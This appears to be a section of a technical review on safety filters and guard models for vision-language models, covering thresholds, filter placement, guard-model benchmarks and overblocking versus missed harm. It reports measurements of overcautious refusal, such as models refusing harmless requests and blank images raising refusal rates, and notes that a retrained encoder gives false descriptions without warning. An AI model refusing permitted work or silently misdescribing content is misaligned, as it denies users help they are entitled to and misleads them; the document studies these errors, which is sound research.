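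Guard models that explain their verdicts pose an extra problem in training, because the verdict is a tiny part of the text. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the words of the verdict more weight when they trained SafeVision, their image filter. If Lᵢ is the error on token i and Mᵢ is its weight, training reduces

loss = Σ MᵢLᵢ / Σ Mᵢ.

In a reply with one token for the verdict and 99 for the explanation, equal weights give the verdict 1% of the total weight. Raising the verdict token's weight to 20 and leaving the others at 1 increases its share to 20/119, or about 17%. Accuracy improved as the researchers raised the weight, then fell when they raised it further.

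### A threshold for each category

A classifier gives a probability, and the operator has to decide how high it must be before the filter blocks a caption. Suppose that p is the probability that a caption breaks a rule, m is the harm done by letting a bad caption through, and b is the harm done by blocking a good one. Blocking is the better choice if pm is greater than (1 − p)b, which is the case when p is above

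t = b / (b + m).

If the newspaper considers a missed threat 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked caption, its threshold for threats is 1/20, or 0.05. It might consider a wrongly blocked joke four times as bad as a missed insult, which gives a threshold of 0.8 for personal abuse. If the classifier gives the clown caption a probability of 0.01 for threats and 0.65 for personal abuse, the caption passes both thresholds. The filter would block it if it used a single threshold of 0.5 for both categories.

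The same reasoning applies to choosing between classifiers. On the hate images in *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. If 5% of a platform's images were hateful, GPT-4V would be the better choice only if a missed hateful image were more than about 30 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. Q16's higher F1 is not enough to decide between them, because F1 doesn't reflect how bad each kind of error is.

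The recommendation to tailor safeguards to each model also makes sense for filters, because the same filter score corresponds to different probabilities of toxicity for different models. Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 5% of a model's replies are toxic, only 46% of the replies the filter blocks would be toxic. At the 47% toxicity rate that Erol and colleagues measured for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 93% of the blocked replies would be toxic. The operator therefore has to recalibrate the scores or set a separate threshold for each model.

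### Where the filter acts

Filtering the training data removes harmful material before the model can learn from it. This changes the model for every user, so it suits material that hardly anybody should get. There is little evidence that it works. Qu and colleagues recommend it, but the share of unsafe training images did not predict the share of unsafe outputs across the four image generators they tested, although four are too few to rule out an effect. For example, DALL·E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images (0.06%) and produced the largest share of hateful images (2.72%).

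Users of an open model can also put the material back. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on a few copies of a hateful meme, which took about 15 minutes. They then had it produce versions aimed at particular people or groups, and 24% of the pictures they checked were successful.

A filter on user input costs little to run, but the input gives little evidence of whether the output will be harmful. When Qu and colleagues removed prompts that contained any of 66 unsafe keywords, the share of unsafe images fell from 14.56% to 9.34%, about two-thirds of its original level. They had used the same keywords to find some of the prompts, so a keyword filter should do unusually well in this test. In the bridge example, the newspaper could not block the meme or the request for a funny caption without also blocking every joke about the mayor.

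*ShieldCLIP* changes the model itself. Poppi and colleagues retrained CLIP so that the embedding of a harmful picture or text moves towards that of a harmless counterpart, while the embeddings of harmless material stay where they were. They then used the retrained CLIP as the vision encoder of a LLaVA model and showed the model 1,000 pictures from a nudity dataset. The share of harmful captions fell from 58.6% to 12.5%.

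The operator can adjust the strength of this effect, much like a threshold. In a test with an image generator, 3.3% of pictures were harmful at the mildest setting and 0.7% at the strongest, but image quality worsened (FID, where lower is better, rose from 15.1 to 19.6).

The drawback is that the user gets a false description without any warning. In one published example, the original model describes a sink full of what looks like blood, while the model with ShieldCLIP describes a sink full of water. For a content moderator or someone who cannot see the picture, a false description could be worse than a refusal.

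The newspaper needs a filter on the output, which can compare the finished caption with the rule. *From Perception to Punchline* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as this kind of filter. The model rates each finished meme for political sensitivity, cultural offensiveness and the risk of spreading it, and it classified 3.3% as high-risk. The newspaper could filter its captions at the same stage but would need different criteria, since a joke about a serving mayor could count as politically sensitive.

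### Fixed classifiers and guard models

A classifier with fixed categories can detect only the harms in its training labels. A guard model takes the policy as input each time, so the operator can change the rule by rewriting the policy. Xu and colleagues measured the speed of both and tested them on several image collections, including one of cigarettes.

| Filter | Kind | Seconds per image | Accuracy on cigarette pictures |
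|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Fixed | 0.03 | 0% |
| Detector from *Unsafe Diffusion* | Fixed | 0.12 | 0% |
| Q16 | Fixed | 0.56 | 52% |
| SafeVision, verdict only | Guard model | 0.07 | 97% |
| SafeVision, with explanation | Guard model | 0.31 | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 0.42 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | General VLM with a policy | 5.01 | 94% |

NudeNet and the *Unsafe Diffusion* detector were not built to find cigarettes, so their zeros are not really errors. Llama Guard 3's results show that giving a model a policy does not guarantee good performance.

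Guard models used to be too slow and expensive for large platforms. In *UnsafeBench*, classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. A platform with a million images a day would have needed 35 processes running in parallel and spent $20,000 a day. At the speed of SafeVision with explanations, four processes would be enough. The prices are out of date, but the comparison explains why researchers kept using small classifiers.

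SafeVision's accuracy also depends on the test. On the two datasets its developers built, it beat GPT-4o by 92.0% to 83.4% and by 91.3% to 75.8%. On the *UnsafeBench* images, it led by only 71.4% to 70.3%.

The designs differ most in practice when an audit finds a new theme. Suppose the newspaper discovers that its model mocks disabled officials. With a design like the *Unsafe Diffusion* detector, it could train one more small network without changing the others, but it would first have to collect and label examples. With a guard model, it could add a definition and a few written examples the same day. If the editors changed their minds about the clown caption and banned all insults before an election, they would have to rewrite only one sentence of the guard model's policy. With a fixed classifier, they would have to relabel every insult in the training data.

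Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision with written definitions of eight new categories: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. With four written examples, the larger version did about as well as the general VLMs, and much better than Llama Guard 3 and another specialised guard model. More than four examples made it worse. A smaller version kept using its old categories.

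The guns, cocaine and fire categories make the test less demanding, because SafeVision's training had already covered weapons, substance abuse, violence and disasters. Gambling and cults are better evidence that a guard model can follow a rule for a harm it was not trained on. PerspectiveVision and ShieldVLM also receive their categories as text, but their developers did not report a comparable test with new categories.

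### Testing whether themes make a better filter

None of these studies shows that a filter informed by an audit's themes works better than one built from a fixed list. *ShieldCLIP* comes closest in its design, because Poppi and colleagues varied the data and the training method separately. With the older method, the share of harmful pictures produced from the I2P prompts fell from 21.8% on the older data to 8.1% on the new data. With the new method, it fell from 7.4% to 3.5%. But the new data had more categories, better labels and newer generators, so the experiment cannot show how much the categories contributed.

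To compare audit themes directly with a standard taxonomy, two teams would need to build filters for the same VLM, with the same labelling budget and the same description of what the operator wants to prevent. One team would write its rules from the 12 MLCommons hazards, and the other from themes found in an audit. Comparing both filters with a third, trained on the same number of replies labelled only "allow" or "block", would show whether categories help at all.

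The test replies should come from models and memes that neither team has used, and should be sampled at random regardless of toxicity score, so that they include politely worded stereotypes. People who do not know how the filters work would look at each meme and reply and decide whether the operator should block the reply. The researchers would then set the thresholds so that every filter wrongly blocked the same share of acceptable replies, say 1%, and compare how many harmful replies each caught.

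If one filter caught 70% of harmful replies and the other caught 80%, about 300 harmful replies would be enough to detect the difference reliably. If 5% of replies are harmful, finding 300 means labelling about 6,000, which is modest compared with the 38,128 that Erol and colleagues collected.

The researchers should also repeat the comparison on new replies from the audited model. If the filter built from themes did better only on those replies, it would probably have learned patterns specific to that model, and the operator would need a new audit for every new model.

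## What filters miss and what they block by mistake

When harm is rare, even a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable outputs will be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90 of these, misses 10 and flags 999 acceptable outputs. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of acceptable outputs.

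Changing the threshold so that the filter misses fewer harmful outputs makes it block more acceptable ones, and vice versa. To reduce both errors, the operator needs a filter that distinguishes harmful outputs from acceptable ones more accurately.

Researchers measure overblocking in two ways, which give very different numbers. In the example, the filter blocks 1% of acceptable outputs, but 92% of the outputs it blocks are acceptable. A user would mostly care about the 1%, which is the chance of losing an acceptable reply, while a moderator who reviews the flags would notice that most of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

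### Borderline content

VLSU, a test by Palaskar and colleagues, measures both missed harmful content and mistaken blocking on difficult material. It rates content as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content refers to a harmful subject without promoting it, often to inform or educate, and a model should answer it with some care.

Each item has three ratings of safe, borderline or unsafe: one for the image, one for the text and one for the combination. Of the 27 possible patterns, 17 occurred in practice. Some don't occur because, for example, adding a picture does not make clearly unsafe text safe. A photograph of a rooftop and the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each safe alone but unsafe together, because the combination suggests suicide. A gruesome historical photograph is unsafe alone but borderline when paired with a question about when the event happened.

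People rated the dataset's 8,187 pairs of real images and mostly machine-written texts. Palaskar and colleagues measured how often two models refused when an instruction stressed either harmlessness or helpfulness.

| Model | Instruction stressed | Safe, refused | Borderline, refused | Unsafe, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 | Harmlessness | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini-1.5 | Helpfulness | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
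| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmlessness | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpfulness | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

At Gemini's rates, the helpfulness instruction would prevent about 2,380 wrong refusals across the whole VLSU dataset and let through about 990 more unsafe requests. Unsafe requests make up a third of VLSU but probably a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, so the same change there would prevent many more wrong refusals for each unsafe request it let through.

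Signal detection theory, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, apply to refusals, can show whether an instruction changes a model's threshold or its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of acceptable ones it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

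separation = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Measured on unsafe and borderline content, the helpfulness instruction raised Gemini's threshold from −0.8 to 0.6, which means fewer refusals, but its separation between the two groups rose only from 1.0 to 1.4. Gemini therefore blocked less borderline content mostly by letting through more unsafe content. With the same instruction, Qwen refused more borderline content and less unsafe content, and its separation fell from 1.3 to 0.7. An operator therefore can't assume that an instruction that reduces overblocking in one model will do so in another.

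Some of the apparent overblocking may reflect doubtful labels. Pairs of annotators agreed about 94% of the time when the image, text and combination were all safe, but only 61% of the time when all three were borderline.

Palaskar and colleagues also asked models to classify the content. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, text and combination were all unsafe, but 20% to 55% when a safe image and a safe text were unsafe together. That range is uncertain because the published agreement figures suggest the dataset has only about 40 such items. The models also tended to rate a combination too severely when its image or text was unsafe on its own. The models are therefore likely to miss harm that arises only from the combination and to block harmless questions about disturbing pictures.

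### Newer models

The refusal test covered only two models, both now old, but the classification test included some newer ones. With borderline content counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an F1 of 74.6%, compared with 64.1% for Gemini-1.5 and 91.0% for people. A model that classifies content correctly may still respond to it badly, so these scores do not measure how often the newer models block content by mistake.

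*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested models on pairs of images that differ in one small area. For example, the answer to "Can I cross now?" depends on the colour of a traffic light. The models could detect most of the hazards they failed to act on, so better image recognition alone would not prevent most of these misses. The result also held for the newer Gemma-4 and Muse Glimmer. Similarly, in 34% of the errors on image-text combinations in VLSU, the model had classified the image and the text correctly when it was given them separately.

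Zhang and colleagues measured how often 17 open models refused 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested some models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B refused 81.4% of the harmless requests and 98.6% of the harmful ones. With reasoning, it refused about half as many harmless requests (40.9%), but also fewer harmful ones (92.7%).

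The same study found that attaching a blank white image to a request can change both error rates.

| Model | Harmless, refused: text only | With blank image | Harmful, refused: text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (safety-trained version) | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |

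In 14 of the 22 settings, the image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests, and the two rates always rose or fell together. Error rates measured with text alone may therefore be wrong for users who attach an image.

A harmful image can also lead a model to refuse a harmless question. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten open models refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions paired with a harmful image, and fewer than 7% of such questions without one. Content moderators and history teachers would meet these refusals more often than most users because they often have to ask about disturbing pictures.

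Closed models that rarely refuse harmless requests do not always handle harmful ones well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic reported good results on both measures for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

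Filters outside the model can block harmless prompts, and tests of the model alone don't detect this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened 7,664 text prompts from public refusal tests. An input classifier stopped 794 of them before they reached Opus 5, including 517 of the 5,914 prompts labelled benign (8.7%). Opus 5 itself refused another 790. The classifier's rate of mistaken blocks is probably much lower in ordinary use, because refusal tests often include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

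Wrong blocks can also add up across checks. OpenAI's image system checks the request, the generator's input and the finished picture. If each check wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable requests, and their errors were independent, the system would block about 3% of acceptable requests.

### Training-data filters and guard models

Users can rephrase a request that a filter has wrongly blocked, but they can't restore text that a filter removed from a model's training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four training-data filters and three guard models on English sentences from web pages. The filters were two word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and two classifiers, Dolma's toxicity filter and HateBERT. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

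The guard models often disagreed. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Stranisci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models' different lists of harms, since Llama Guard's comes from Meta's usage policy and gives much weight to privacy and intellectual property. All three models agreed more with the list of sexual words than with any other filter.

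None of the four filters checks for privacy violations, intellectual property violations, or politically sensitive content. Among 257,210 sentences that passed all four, each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Intellectual property accounted for 34.7% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts and privacy for 33.9%, while politics accounted for 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's. These verdicts show what the filters do not cover, but many may be false alarms, so they are a poor measure of how much harm the filters missed.

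The next table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged, by the people or region mentioned.

| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
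| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The differences between groups may also partly reflect what the sentences were about. Nearly all the sentences about Central America contained a word from the list of sexual words, so many could come from pornographic pages, in which case some of the flags would be correct.

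Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guard models. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen character as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. But the sample was deliberately chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.46). The audit is therefore good evidence that the systems flag some harmless text about women and transgender people, but it does not show how much such text they remove overall.

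In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter for image-text training data that keeps a pair only if the CLIP embeddings of its image and text are similar enough. The filter is meant to select for quality, but it excluded data about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries more often than other data. Many images from sexually explicit websites passed both this filter and a separate one for explicit content.

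### Moderation tools for generated images

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, compared three moderation tools (OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma) with human labels for 1,500 images from five open generators. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
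|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% | 59% / 37% |
| Sexually explicit | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% | 10% / 20% |
| Self-harm | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% | 9% / 59% |
| Hate speech | 4% / 4% | 100% / 7% | 22% / 56% |
| Stereotypes | 5% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 32% |

The tools detected violence best, but even the OpenAI service missed almost a third of the violent images. It also missed 70% of the sexual images and 85% of those showing self-harm. The threshold was much of the problem in these two categories, because the service's scores ranked harmful images well above harmless ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm. A lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful images but also caused more false alarms.

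A different threshold would not help the tools detect stereotypes, because the area under the curve was between 0.46 and 0.49 for all three, about the same as guessing. ShieldGemma did best on hate speech, at 0.64. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma had no category for either harm, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used each tool's highest score in any category. The results therefore show a gap in what these tools cover, and a guard model with a written definition of stereotypes might do better.

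People also found stereotypes and hate speech harder to judge. The annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech, compared with 0.85 for both violence and sexual content. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, so they may have missed stereotypes that are familiar elsewhere.

Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where harm is rarer. About a third of the labelled images were violent, so the OpenAI service's 93% precision means it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the non-violent ones. At that rate, if only 1 image in 1,000 were violent, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. The false alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary pictures, since the service flagged only about 0.3% of images made from news captions as violent. But even at 0.3%, fewer than a fifth of its flags would be correct.

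### Which error dominates in each category

No study has used the same filter to measure both missed content and mistaken blocks across political ridicule, stereotypes, humour and explicit material, so the judgements in the last column are partly inferences.

| Category | Acceptable, but at risk of being blocked | Harmful, but easy to miss | Error that probably dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ridicule | "Only a clown throws a party for half a bridge." | "The builder paid her to leave it unfinished." | Overblocking |
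| Stereotypes | "Transgender women led the march across the bridge." | "With three children at home, she was never going to finish a bridge." | Missed harm |
| Humour | "The joke calls the mayor an idiot for opening half a bridge." | "Parking went well today", beside a woman and a dented car | Missed harm, with weak evidence |
| Explicit images | A photograph from a medical textbook | A fake nude of a real teacher | Missed harm at the usual threshold |

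Filters probably block acceptable political ridicule more often than they miss harmful ridicule, because most ridicule of politicians is acceptable and many filters respond to insults or to politics as a subject. The June audit provides some evidence for this. The two students cited the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences, and slanted framing as a reason to remove only 17. All three guard models flagged a sentence that accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. One student wanted to keep it as a political opinion, but another reader might call it a false allegation. False allegations are the main harm that filters are likely to miss in political ridicule.

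With stereotypes, the main error filters make is missing harmful content. The evidence is more direct for images, where all three moderation tools did no better than guessing at recognising stereotypes. The evidence for text is indirect and comes from the low toxicity scores that polite stereotypes tend to get. Missed harm and mistaken blocking can affect the same group. A filter might pass a condescending remark about a transgender woman and block a factual sentence about her because it contains the word "sex".

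Neither the June audit nor the October study measured errors for jokes separately. Filters that rely on vocabulary probably overblock explanations of jokes. For memes, missed harm seems more likely to be the main error, because the meaning often depends on the image and text together, and the models in VLSU did worst on such combinations. Newer models scored as low as 44% on memes with implicit harm, which fits this view. Overblocking could still be the more common error on a site where nearly all jokes are harmless and the filter flags every rude word.

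Whether a filter more often misses explicit images or blocks other images by mistake depends largely on the threshold and the tool. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's service missed far more sexual images than it wrongly flagged, while Rekognition caught 71% of them, but about a third of its flags were wrong. An operator can therefore partly choose which error to accept. A lower threshold would catch more fake nudes of real people but also block nudes made with consent.

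It is harder to judge whether filters block too much or too little sexual text. A word list will flag sex education and health advice because of their vocabulary, but all four training-data filters passed an advertisement for webcam performers that one of the students considered degrading. The students gave the sexualised treatment of sex workers as a reason to remove 41 sentences, and wanted to keep 22 so that sex workers remain visible. A longer word list would catch more such advertisements, but it would probably remove more of what sex workers write about their own lives.
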